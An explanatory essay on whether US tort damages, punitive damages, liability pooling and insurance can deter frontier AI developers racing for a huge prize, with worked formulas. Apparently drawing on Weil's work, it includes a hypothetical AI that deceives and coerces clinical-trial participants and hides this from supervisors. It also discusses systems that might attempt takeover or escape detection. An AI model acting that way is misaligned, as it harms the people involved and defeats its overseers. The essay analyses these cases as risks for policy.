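# Damages awards and the value of winning a frontier AI race

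## Awards, prizes and the choice a developer makes

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A few of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are competing to build the most capable systems first, and investors have bet very large sums on the outcome. When one of these systems injures somebody in the United States, the law that applies is mostly tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people sue whoever caused the injury for money.

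Damages for a single death are tiny compared with the market value of a leading AI developer. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finished its first day of trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion if shares promised but not yet issued are included, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). American regulators value a human life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, and tort judgments for a death tend to be somewhat lower, according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview with a law professor who wants to widen the liability of AI companies. At $10 million a death, damages would match Anthropic's $1.3 trillion market value only after 130,000 deaths. Market value is only a rough measure of what winning is worth, since a developer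 that loses the race would still be worth something. Under what conditions, if any, can the prospect of such awards change how a company pursues a position that investors value in trillions?

### How tort law works

Torts are civil wrongs other than breach of contract, such as a car accident, a punch in the face or a botched operation. Judges have made most of this law case by case, each of the 50 states has its own version, and legislatures can change it. The central duty is to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung stress in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that this duty does not depend on a contract. A developer owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so if a worm written by its model destroys a stranger's computers, the stranger may sue just as a paying customer may.

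Under negligence, the ordinary form of liability, an injured person must prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Courts judge carelessness by looking at expert opinion, safety statutes and industry practice. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took all due care. One branch of strict liability covers only "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and courts seldom add to the list. Another covers some product defects, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is therefore the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. But its duty of care covers purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances,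 so a consumer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent might have no claim against anyone.

A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, the part of an award that covers the loss. In theory, they leave the victim indifferent between being injured and compensated and never being injured. If the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, the court may add punitive damages to punish and deter. The judge decides whether punitive damages are available, and the jury sets the amount within constitutional limits on the punitive ratio (punitive damages divided by compensatory damages). The award is the total the court orders, whether or not the plaintiff can collect it. Most viable claims settle before a court makes an award, but the parties bargain over what a court would probably have done, so the likely award still affects the settlement amount.

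When a company sells a product to a customer, some of the risk falls on third parties who had no say in the sale. Economists call such a harm an externality. The price of the product does not reflect it, so the company has little financial reason to prevent it. In theory, if the company must pay for the harm, it will buy precautions for as long as they cost less than the harm they avert. For this to work, the company must expect to pay at the time it makes its decision, years before any jury returns a verdict. Weil says on AXRP that juries do not even need to be accurate, so long as their errors do not lean consistently one way. He claims only that the tort system could, with changes, get companies to take the right amount of care, not that it does so now.

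Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists lawsuits that accuse OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT of encouraging suicides, feeding the delusions of a man who killed his mother, and enabling a mass shooting at Florida State University. In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026), Stan reported that courts have rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots. Internet companies have long relied on this federal statute, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google liable for a young woman's depression and suicidality because they gave users of Instagram and YouTube too little warning of the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Design to Prevent Youth Mental Health Harms* (2026), which recounts that verdict, expects appeals.

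### The decision

One of the suits against OpenAI describes the choice at issue fairly exactly. Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself, and his parents blame ChatGPT. Their complaint, as Ramakrishnan summarises it, alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by one day, and that months of planned safety evaluation shrank to one week. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In its answer, it says that it tested the model thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and that the model passed.

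Whoever is right about GPT-4o, developers face this kind of decision routinely. A precaution lowers the chance of harm but costs money or takes time, during which a rival may get ahead. Examples include another month of testing or, as Weil suggests, a six-month wait for better tools for seeing inside a model. In its share prospectus, Anthropic concedes that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the risks also include lawsuits over harm from its models. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same document as saying that Anthropic will not slow development unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose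 to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. That is one critic's reading of a legal filing, but it fits the pressure that the Raine complaint describes.

Consider a developer that cares only about money. It gains by skipping a precaution if

ΔP × W + c > Δq × min(D, A) / (1 + r)^T

where

- ΔP is the rise in its chance of winning the race if it skips the precaution;
- W is the prize, the present value of winning the race rather than losing it;
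- c is the money that it saves directly, on staff, computing and the like;
- Δq is the added chance of a harm that ends in a paid judgment;
- D is the award;
- A is what the developer can pay, out of its assets and its insurance;
- r is the yearly discount rate, which reflects that a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today;
- T is the number of years until payment.

Skipping is profitable if the race gain plus the money saved exceeds the expected liability. The race gain, ΔP × W, is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the value of winning. The expected liability, which is the whole right-hand side, is the added risk of a judgment multiplied by the payable award and discounted for the delay. The formula uses the payable award, the smaller of D and A, instead of D because a firm has no financial reason to fear the part of a judgment that it could never pay (the judgment-proof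 problem).

A factory owner deciding whether to skip a boiler's yearly inspection illustrates the terms, with invented numbers. The inspection costs $40,000 and stops production for a week. Without the stoppage, the owner could deliver samples sooner, which would add ten percentage points to the chance of winning a contract worth $1 million in profit. Skipping is therefore worth $140,000, made up of $100,000 of race gain and $40,000 of savings. But it also raises the chance that the boiler bursts and injures the neighbours from 1% to 3%. Suppose that every burst leads to a $12 million award, that the owner could pay up to $20 million, and that payment comes after four years at a discount rate of 5%. The award is then worth about $9.9 million today, so the two-point increase in risk adds about $197,000 in expected damages. This is more than the $140,000 gained by skipping, so the owner pays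 for the inspection.

Skipping would become profitable if the owner could pay only $6 million, because the expected liability would fall to about $99,000, although the neighbours would be in just as much danger. It would also become profitable if the contract were worth $5 million, even for an owner who could cover the full award, because the race gain alone would be $500,000. A frontier developer resembles the owner with the $5 million contract, but the prize is far larger. With a prize of $1 trillion, each percentage point of ΔP is worth $10 billion.

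The liability rule also affects Δq. The calculation above assumed strict liability, under which the owner pays for a burst whether or not the boiler was inspected, so skipping the inspection adds two percentage points of risk. Under negligence, an owner who had inspected the boiler could expect to pay nothing, provided the court agreed that an inspection amounted to reasonable care. Skipping the inspection would then raise the chance of a paid judgment from zero to 3% and the expected liability to about $296,000. Negligence can therefore create a stronger incentive to take a particular precaution than strict liability does, but only if the victims can prove that the owner skipped it and a jury would have expected it. There is little settled practice in safety research on new AI models, so neither condition is safe to assume there.

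This simplified formula holds the size of the harm fixed. For a precaution that makes accidents less severe but no less frequent, one would have to calculate the expected liability with and without the precaution and take the difference. The formula also leaves out everything except damages and the race, including reputation, regulators, and the consciences of the people who run the company.

### Stopping, care and compensation

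Liability might stop a firm from racing, make it race more carefully, or do neither and still compensate victims. People often fail to distinguish these effects, and so treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

Damages can more easily persuade a developer to take care than to quit the race, largely because taking care reduces its chance of winning (ΔP) by less. A developer that quits gives up its entire chance. If that chance is 30% and the prize is $1 trillion, quitting makes financial sense only if the expected liability from carrying on exceeds $300 billion, less whatever the developer saves by quitting. An extra week of testing might lower the same developer's chance by a tenth of a percentage point, an expected loss of $1 billion. (Both percentages are illustrations; nobody has measured them.) Damages could therefore be useful even if they cannot end the race, because an award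 far too small to make a developer quit could still be a good reason to test for another week.

Legal economists similarly distinguish how much of an activity someone does from how carefully they do it. Their stock example is a truck driver who takes a longer route to the shop because it is prettier. However carefully he drives, the extra miles put pedestrians at risk, yet hardly any court would call the detour negligent. Strict liability would make him bear the cost of that risk anyway. Weil argues from this that a developer who builds a dangerous AI system carefully cannot be found negligent for deciding to build it. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model with a large remaining risk can just as naturally be described as a lack of care, and that courts have long treated some conduct as too dangerous to undertake. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for instance, a Pennsylvania court held that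 a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In his view, a developer that defended releasing a model by pleading that it had no way to reduce a serious danger would be inviting punitive damages.

Ramakrishnan seems to have the stronger argument about the release of a particular model, but his cases do not support much beyond that. A court judges the product that hurt the plaintiff, and finding that a company should have held back one model is very different from finding that it should not have been racing.

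How well damages compensate a family can differ from how much they deter a developer. Character.AI, a chatbot company that investors once valued at a billion dollars, faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and, together with Google, settled a group of them in January 2026. By October it was bankrupt, as Dupré reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Anyone with an open claim against a bankrupt company joins a queue of creditors, however much the threat of suits may once have worried its managers. A developer as rich as Anthropic, which had about $131 billion on hand before its listing by thezvi's count, could pay a $10 million award with less than a ten-thousandth of that money. The family would receive the full award, but the company would have almost no financial reason to change its behavior.

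The comparison assumes that courts will certainly be able to enforce a judgment when payment falls due, which is the assumption most favourable to liability. Weil, in AXRP, describes harms that are "practically non-compensable". They include damages too large for any company or insurer to pay, which the formula already handles by capping the award at A. They also include human extinction and disruption so severe that the legal system no longer functions. Nobody could collect damages after harms of this second kind, so the right-hand side of the comparison would be zero whatever the size of D. Courts might also stop functioning before a claim for a smaller harm is resolved, since van der Merwe and colleagues put the time from filing to final judgment at several years and sometimes decades. A developer that saw only an even chance of working courts by then would halve its expected liability.

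## The view that the prize outweighs any award

The most pessimistic view of liability is that a frontier developer will treat damages as one more cost of winning. In the formula above, this means the race gain exceeds the expected liability whatever a jury decides. The argument has three parts. First, whoever builds the most capable systems first gains so much that even slightly better odds of doing so are worth billions. Second, liability is limited to what the developer can pay. Third, a developer that expects its rivals to build the same systems anyway will think its own restraint does little for safety.

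### What the leader gains

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) calls the advantages of being first to market with a highly capable general-purpose model "plausibly enormous". They include a disproportionate share of customers, easier access to capital and perhaps geopolitical leverage. A developer that moves computing power and money from capability to safety risks losing ground to rivals that do not.

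Some people value the prize even more highly because they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task, to lead to systems that let their owner take control over everyone else, for instance by military force. On this view, no award could match the prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes and rejects this reasoning. It argues that racing is in nobody's interests, including the likely winner's, because it increases risks that the winner would also face. If that is right, W is smaller than the racers think. But developers act on their own estimate of W, so the argument changes their behavior only if they accept it.

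The heads of the leading companies describe AGI as a matter of humanity's survival. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly thinks that whether they are right hardly matters for predicting how they will compete. He calls their contest an "existential" race for market share and cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue.

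Trout claims that the race discourages safety work on rare catastrophes, but not all safety work. Customers dislike chatbots that make things up, so the company that solves this problem will win business from the others. Work on rare catastrophes brings no such reward, and its benefits may come only after the race is over. As evidence of neglect, he cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part because fewer respondents chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday failures such as biased decisions. The survey is fairly weak evidence, since it recorded what researchers wanted rather than what companies spent.

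A startup that falls behind in the race may also lose its investors and have to close, or sell itself to owners who will push harder. Trout argues that its managers probably worry more about this than about a lawsuit over a disaster that may never happen. He was writing when the startups were losing money quickly. Anthropic has since become profitable, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 by thezvi's count, but it has also committed to roughly $800 billion in computing spending. Its prospectus warns that slower growth could strain its liquidity and increase the risk of default, NDTV Profit reports. Even a rich developer may therefore feel that it cannot safely slow down.

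### What a court can take

The formula caps liability at what the developer can pay, which could be far less than the harm. Friedman gives estimates of $125 billion for the damage done by Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A developer that could pay $100 billion would cover 80% of the first sum and less than 1% of the second. It would lose the same $100 billion either way, so it would have no financial reason to spend more on preventing a pandemic than on preventing an equally likely hurricane-sized loss.

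Friedman says that the race makes this judgment-proof problem worse. It raises the cost of a precaution, while the limit on payment reduces the damages a developer would avoid by taking it.

The award may also be smaller than the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for a very large harm because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair or bad for society. The victims would then not be fully compensated even if the company could afford to pay for all of the harm.

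Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, used to treat inability to pay as the industry's main problem, but now thinks that other pressures matter at least as much. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, which Alphabet or Microsoft could pay but several startups could not. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident.

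Many readers will share that intuition, but it does not show that awards cannot matter. The cash requirement changes only how much the company can pay (A). An executive who expects no judgment near $20 billion would ignore the requirement, even if he would worry a great deal about a judgment he did expect.

### Rivals who build anyway

In remarks that Friedman quotes, Musk, who runs the developer xAI, said that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make the Terminator real. He then concluded that it would happen whether or not he took part, and that "you can either be a spectator or a participant." He preferred to participate. Friedman treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slow down.

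Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts this reasoning into a formal model. Two players race to deploy AGI, and if the system turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe. With some letters changed to avoid a clash with the formula above, the expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − s)pV − (1 − p)K − I

follower: spV − (1 − p)K

where

- V is the value of a safe AGI;
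- s is the share of that value that goes to the follower;
- p is the chance that the system is safe;
- K is the loss that each player suffers if it is not;
- I is the leader's cost of deploying.

Leading beats following if (1 − 2s)pV > I. The catastrophe K drops out because both players lose the same amount no matter which of them deploys, so even a very large K gives neither a reason to let the other go first. This assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy with the same chance of disaster. A player that believes it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to hurry, and that reason grows with K.

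Damages are different, because victims sue the company whose system hurt them, not its rivals. Suppose the leader alone must pay B if its system proves unsafe. Leading then beats following only if (1 − 2s)pV > I + (1 − p)B, so every extra dollar of B makes deploying first less attractive. Expecting rivals to build anyway can therefore outweigh a developer's fear of a shared disaster, but the developer must still account for damages that it alone would pay.

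The bill, B, might have to be huge, though. In an example with invented numbers, an AGI is worth $1 trillion, has a 90% chance of being safe and costs $100 billion to deploy, while a follower gets nothing. B would have to exceed $8 trillion before following became the better choice. If the follower kept 40% of the value, $800 billion would be enough.

Tan's B is a deposit rather than a court award. The developer would pay it before deployment and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. The equations do not quite match this design, because in them the developer loses B only if the system is unsafe. If the developer were sure to lose B by deploying without a certificate, the $8 trillion in the example would fall to $800 billion.

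Liability does not cover some of the harm done by racing. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, imagines a developer that releases details of its model and how it was trained. Lagging companies catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care. Weil wants liability at the centre of AI governance, but thinks that if somebody is eventually hurt, making the first developer pay would be neither appropriate nor feasible because the chain of causes is too long. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that one company's careless practices could weaken the incentive for others to be careful. They add that liability restrains a company only as far as the company expects to do harm, so the most enthusiastic developers may be those most optimistic about their own models.

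There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices increased a player's private risk of a setback, which applied only if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

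Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose Unsafe. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although the statistical evidence for this was less consistent. On their face, these results support the pessimists, because the setback, like damages, falls only on the player who took the risk. But players were also more likely to switch to Safe after the opponent had played Safe, which counts against the view that a developer's restraint achieves nothing. The findings about opponents and race position came from exploratory analysis that was not planned in advance, and volunteers in a short game may be a poor guide to how companies with boards and lawyers behave.

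### Any award, or only today's awards

The statement that the prize outweighs any award can mean that no award could change a racing developer's choices or, more weakly, that awards under present law are too small to do so.

Friedman holds the weak claim. He wants other frontier developers to pay whatever the responsible one cannot, which would be pointless if damages could not influence them. Trout and Weil hold it too. Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, and Weil would add punitive damages in near-miss cases, though he accepts that liability fails for uninsurable risks that give no warning. Van der Merwe and colleagues are less optimistic about reform. They expect even a perfectly calibrated tort system to deter far too little, and would choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one, but they still think the threat of judgments and costly settlements can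 make companies safer.

Tan comes closest to claiming that the prize outweighs any award, writing that forfeiting a large liability can become "a rational price to pay" for total strategic dominance. But Tan also finds that even a partial liability deters somewhat. The players in the paper are sovereign states, modelled on the United States and China, and an American tort court has much less power over a government than over a company.

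Taken literally, the claim that the prize outweighs any award is false for any finite prize, because a large enough award would exceed it if the court could collect. The claim becomes plausible when the developer can pay only a limited amount. Leaving delay aside, the developer can then expect to lose at most Δq × A from skipping a precaution, where Δq is the resulting increase in the chance of a judgment and A is the most it can pay. If it could pay $100 billion and skipping the precaution raised the chance of a judgment by one percentage point, that maximum would be $1 billion. With a $1 trillion prize, damages could then motivate the developer to take the precaution only if taking it reduced the chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

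The best reply to the pessimists is that they compare the whole prize with one award. Few decisions put the whole prize at stake, since a developer that tests a model for another week stays in the race. But one careless release can injure many people and lead to many awards. The pessimists can answer that small delays add up, but so do the damages avoided. Their answer is strongest in a very close race, where a single week might decide the winner.

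Which side is right depends largely on facts that nobody has established, most importantly how much a particular precaution lowers the chance of winning, but also how much a developer keeps if it comes second. Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 offers a hint about the second: by thezvi's account, its models had slipped in practical quality relative to its rivals', yet its revenue grew by 45% in three months. A developer can evidently fall behind for a while and prosper, but one good quarter would not reassure someone who expects the first AGI to settle everything.

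It also matters whether rivals would show restraint if one company did, as the players in the experiment sometimes did, and whether executives think about damages at all when they set a release date. Lawsuits may help answer the second question, since plaintiffs can demand a company's internal records and see whether anyone weighed the likely damages before the launch.

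## The view that awards can be made large enough

Supporters of stronger liability mostly accept that damages under current law are too small to restrain a frontier developer. But courts and legislatures decide how to calculate an award and who must help pay it, so they could make awards larger and easier to collect. Supporters consider awards large enough if a developer should expect to pay for all the harm it risks, which may be more or less than the value of winning the race.

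### The 1/p rule

Companies that hurt people often escape paying, because the victims may not know who hurt them or may find a lawsuit too expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If p is the probability that a wrongdoer has to pay, the court should multiply the damages by 1/p.

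Suppose a company causes $10 million of harm and p, the probability that it has to pay damages, is 25%. If courts award only compensatory damages, the company expects to pay $2.5 million, so it will not spend $6 million on a precaution that would prevent the harm. With a multiplier of four, the award is $40 million and the company expects to pay $10 million, so it buys the precaution. The punitive ratio is three, because $30 million of the award is punitive and $10 million is compensatory.

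This calculation does not depend on how badly the company behaved. Calandrillo (2012) therefore sees no justification for requiring malicious or reprehensible conduct before a court may award punitive damages, but warns that enormous awards for merely offensive behavior can deter too much and raise prices. The calculation does not depend on the company's wealth either. In *Philip Morris v. Williams*, a brief written with the Cato Institute, Shavell and Polinsky argue that large and small companies both base their decisions on profits, so damages equal to the harm generally give both enough reason to take care. A court that followed this argument would not increase an award just because the defendant was worth $1.3 trillion.

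This reasoning works less well in a race, because part of the winner's gain comes from its rivals' losses. Suppose that by skipping a test a developer takes $20 billion of profit from a rival and imposes $10 billion of expected harm on the public. Society is worse off, but the developer comes out $10 billion ahead even after paying for the harm in full. Weil concedes that winner-take-all races may distort the market in ways beyond the harm to third parties. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, also finds technical exceptions to the rule. Under some ways of setting penalties the best multiplier is lower than 1/p, and under others it may be lower or higher.

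### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

The rule gives no usable answer for uninsurable risks. If nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe, p is zero, and no multiplier can make up for that. Weil's solution is to collect the money earlier, in lawsuits over smaller accidents. He set out the scheme in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and was still presenting its main parts in February 2026, according to a Harvard College notice (2026).

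Weil begins with strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he wants courts to classify the development of frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Courts could do this under existing doctrine, but he doubts they will. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability for businesses could hurt the people it is meant to protect, because it raises the cost of insuring against injury.

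Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, and the developer could deploy it only after persuading an insurer to sell an affordable policy or investors to put up the capital instead. Even a chief executive who thought the danger imaginary would have to convince an insurer, whose business depends on caution.

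The most unusual part of the scheme is punitive damages in near-miss cases, which are lawsuits over a modest harm that nearly became a catastrophe or shows the risk of one. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages total $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm is therefore $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each. Weil would let the law divert part of this money into an AI safety fund, which would reduce the participants' windfall without reducing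 what the developer pays.

If there are several plaintiffs with different injuries, the court has to divide the punitive damages among them. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for one plaintiff's share:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

where

- S is the punitive damages that the plaintiff receives;
- N is the total uninsurable harm that a reasonable developer would have expected from its decision, such as the $2 billion above;
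- C_P is the plaintiff's compensatory damages;
- C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the same decision;
- E_P is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury;
- E_A is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

The elasticity measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's small harm also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2.

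If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, the expected loss is $80 billion at the $10 million per life that American regulators use, although applying an American figure to everyone is a simplification. Weil uses the same odds in his illustration but does not put a dollar value on extinction. If the system were certain to cause one accident with $100 million in compensatory damages, the plaintiffs would receive the whole $80 billion, or 800 times their compensatory damages.

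Suppose two accidents each caused $50 million of harm. In one, the system deceived patients, and the precautions against deception have an elasticity of 1. In the other, it confused milligrams with micrograms, and the precautions against such mistakes have an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6, so the deceived patients receive about $67 billion and the victims of the second accident about $13 billion. The developer still pays $80 billion in total, because elasticity only affects how the money is divided.

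For a developer competing for a $1 trillion prize, $80 billion is worth eight percentage points of the chance of winning. Leaving delay aside, the developer would take a precaution that removed the risk of extinction even if it lowered its chance of winning by seven points. The $100 million in compensatory damages would justify giving up only a hundredth of a percentage point. Weil's proposal could therefore change decisions that ordinary damages would not, if a court could impose and collect such an award.

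The $80 billion is correct only because the accident was certain. If its probability had been 10%, a developer facing the same award would expect to pay $8 billion, and the 1/p rule would require an award of $800 billion. Weil's formula can produce this result, since a 10% chance of $100 million makes C_T equal to $10 million and C_P / C_T equal to 10. But he also says that estimating C_T means working out how much harm the system has actually done. On that reading, the developer would pay too little whenever a near miss was unlikely.

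Even a correct award soon exceeds what a developer can pay. If a company could pay $1 trillion, the award for any extinction risk above one in 80,000 would bankrupt it. Fear of bankruptcy might make the company very careful to avoid a near miss, but damages would give it no reason to reduce a one-in-a-hundred risk of extinction to one in a thousand, since either would bankrupt it. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%. That estimate is for AI as a whole, but if a single release carried a hundredth of that risk, N would be $40 trillion. Weil's scheme is best suited to risks much smaller than those many experts fear.

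### Missing and suppressed warnings

Some catastrophes may happen without a near miss first. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that such a system might instead try to take control and fail, or might pursue only a narrow goal, regardless of whether it was caught. He added that developers need only expect near misses, because the threat of punitive damages could make them careful enough that none occurred.

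For punitive damages to cover the largest harms, near misses must still be far more likely than catastrophes. Weil estimates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. He puts the upper limit of current policies at around $10 billion, so the largest harm covered would be $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, it would be $100 billion, less than the damage done by Hurricane Katrina. Nobody knows the true ratio. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval for new models, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

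A developer might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. For example, it could train a system not to deceive patients in clinical trials without fixing whatever would lead the system to deceive people when the stakes were higher. Weil responds to this problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his paper. He says courts should give heavy weight to the elasticity, which is how much preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk, and award punitive damages only to that extent. Under his formula, a developer that cuts compensable harm from $100 million to $50 million without changing the risk of extinction still owes $80 billion in punitive damages.

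This answer holds only while the developer can pay. Suppose a company can pay $1 trillion and its system has a 10% chance of a near miss. The correct award is $800 billion, so the expected liability is $80 billion. If the company trains away most of the warning signs and the chance of a near miss falls to 1%, the correct award rises to $8 trillion. The company can pay only $1 trillion of that, so its expected liability falls to $10 billion even though the danger to everybody else is the same, and it would fall to zero if the company removed every near miss.

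Weil suggests that compulsory insurance would guard against developers who do not expect near misses. But an insurer that expected no near misses would also expect no claims, so it would have little reason to raise the premium. Weil accepts that developers and their insurers might both rationally ignore a catastrophe if they were confident that no small accident would come first. Insurance is better suited to correcting for overconfident executives than for a lack of warning accidents.

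### Judges and juries

To apply the formula, a jury would need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil proposes that experts use evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it tends to behave. For each route to catastrophe, they would estimate the probability that the model could follow it and the probability that it would do so if it could. They would multiply these two probabilities by the size of the harm, then add up the results for every route. The total is a lower bound on N, since the experts may have missed some routes. They would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at the time, and not adjust it because an accident later occurred.

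Weil argues that regulators face the same difficulty, since no one can tell whether a safety rule is worth its cost without some idea of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is a fair point, but a regulator can often manage with a much rougher estimate. To justify a $10 million test, it needs to know only that the test would prevent more than $10 million of expected harm. A jury has to choose a sum, and if it thinks the risk is one in 100,000 when it is one in a million, it will award $800 billion instead of $80 billion.

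Weil believes that such errors do not matter much if they cancel out, but with probabilities this small, they may not. Overestimating a risk tenfold raises an award by far more dollars than underestimating it tenfold lowers it. Suppose the correct award for a one-in-a-million risk is $80 billion, but half of all juries put the risk ten times too high and the other half put it ten times too low. The awards would be $800 billion and $8 billion, with an average of $404 billion, about five times the correct amount.

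The economist Robin Hanson has proposed replacing the jury's estimate with a fixed formula. He would list the ways an AI system might kill everyone and increase punitive damages with the number of them that applied to the accident. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and notes that juries would still have to use judgment, since many of the items are matters of degree. But he would welcome a better formula, and a legislature could write one into a statute.

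Judges would also have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages. The constitutional limits on the punitive ratio might still rule out a multiple of 800, or even the 200 in the clinical trial. Weil knows of no precedent for calculating punitive damages from an unrealized risk. *On the consideration of potential harm in the award of punitive damages* reports that several empirical studies have found that juries and courts take account of potential harm, so they may already do something similar informally. But being vaguely influenced by potential harm falls far short of ordering a company to pay for it in full.

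On AXRP, Weil advised against counting on the courts to adopt his proposal, pointing out that they had not followed Polinsky and Shavell, whom he called much more prestigious than himself. A statute is more promising, partly because a legislature can announce the rule before the first accident, whereas a court has to wait for a case. If AI progressed very quickly, a developer might have made its most dangerous decisions before any such case was over.

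### Making more money available

Some authors would ease the judgment-proof problem by drawing on money from parties other than the responsible company. Under Friedman's shared residual liability, if one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the others would have to cover the rest. If the harm was $300 billion and the responsible company could pay $100 billion, its rivals would owe the remaining $200 billion, in proportion to how risky each of them was. Friedman borrows the idea from the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

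Friedman expects the developers to start watching one another, since each could lose billions through a rival's carelessness. They might agree on safety standards and outside audits, share tools for controlling dangerous behavior, or set up a jointly owned insurer that charged careless members more. This would require competitors to cooperate a good deal, so he suggests exempting them from antitrust law for this purpose.

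Economists would worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears part of the cost. Friedman's main safeguard is that the rivals would pay nothing until the responsible company ran out of money. But he also thinks bankrupting a company might be a mistake if, for example, it was close to a major safety breakthrough. In that case the rivals could pay sooner and treat the money as a loan. He adds that a developer that can't pay in full already shifts part of the cost to its victims. Under his scheme, that cost would fall on companies that could do something about it.

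If the responsible company must run out of money before the others pay, pooling does not affect its own incentive to be careful, because the most it can lose is still everything it has. Any improvement has to come from pressure by its rivals, and it is unclear how much of its work they could see or what they could do if they disliked it. Friedman also suggests measuring riskiness by computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These show how big a developer is but not how careful it is, so a developer could reduce its share by growing more slowly but not by testing for another month.

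The amount the pool could pay would also be limited. Weil was replying to a commenter who wanted to divide liability among programmers, operators and companies when he estimated that joint liability increases the largest compensable harm less than tenfold. The same is probably true of pooling a handful of frontier developers.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would rely on insurers instead. His model is the American nuclear industry, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the liability of power companies and requires them to insure up to that limit. AI developers' insurance would cover only accidents that caused or easily could have caused a catastrophe, with a limit well above what the developer could pay. Liability would be strict, and victims could sue only the developer, which would simplify the insurer's calculations.

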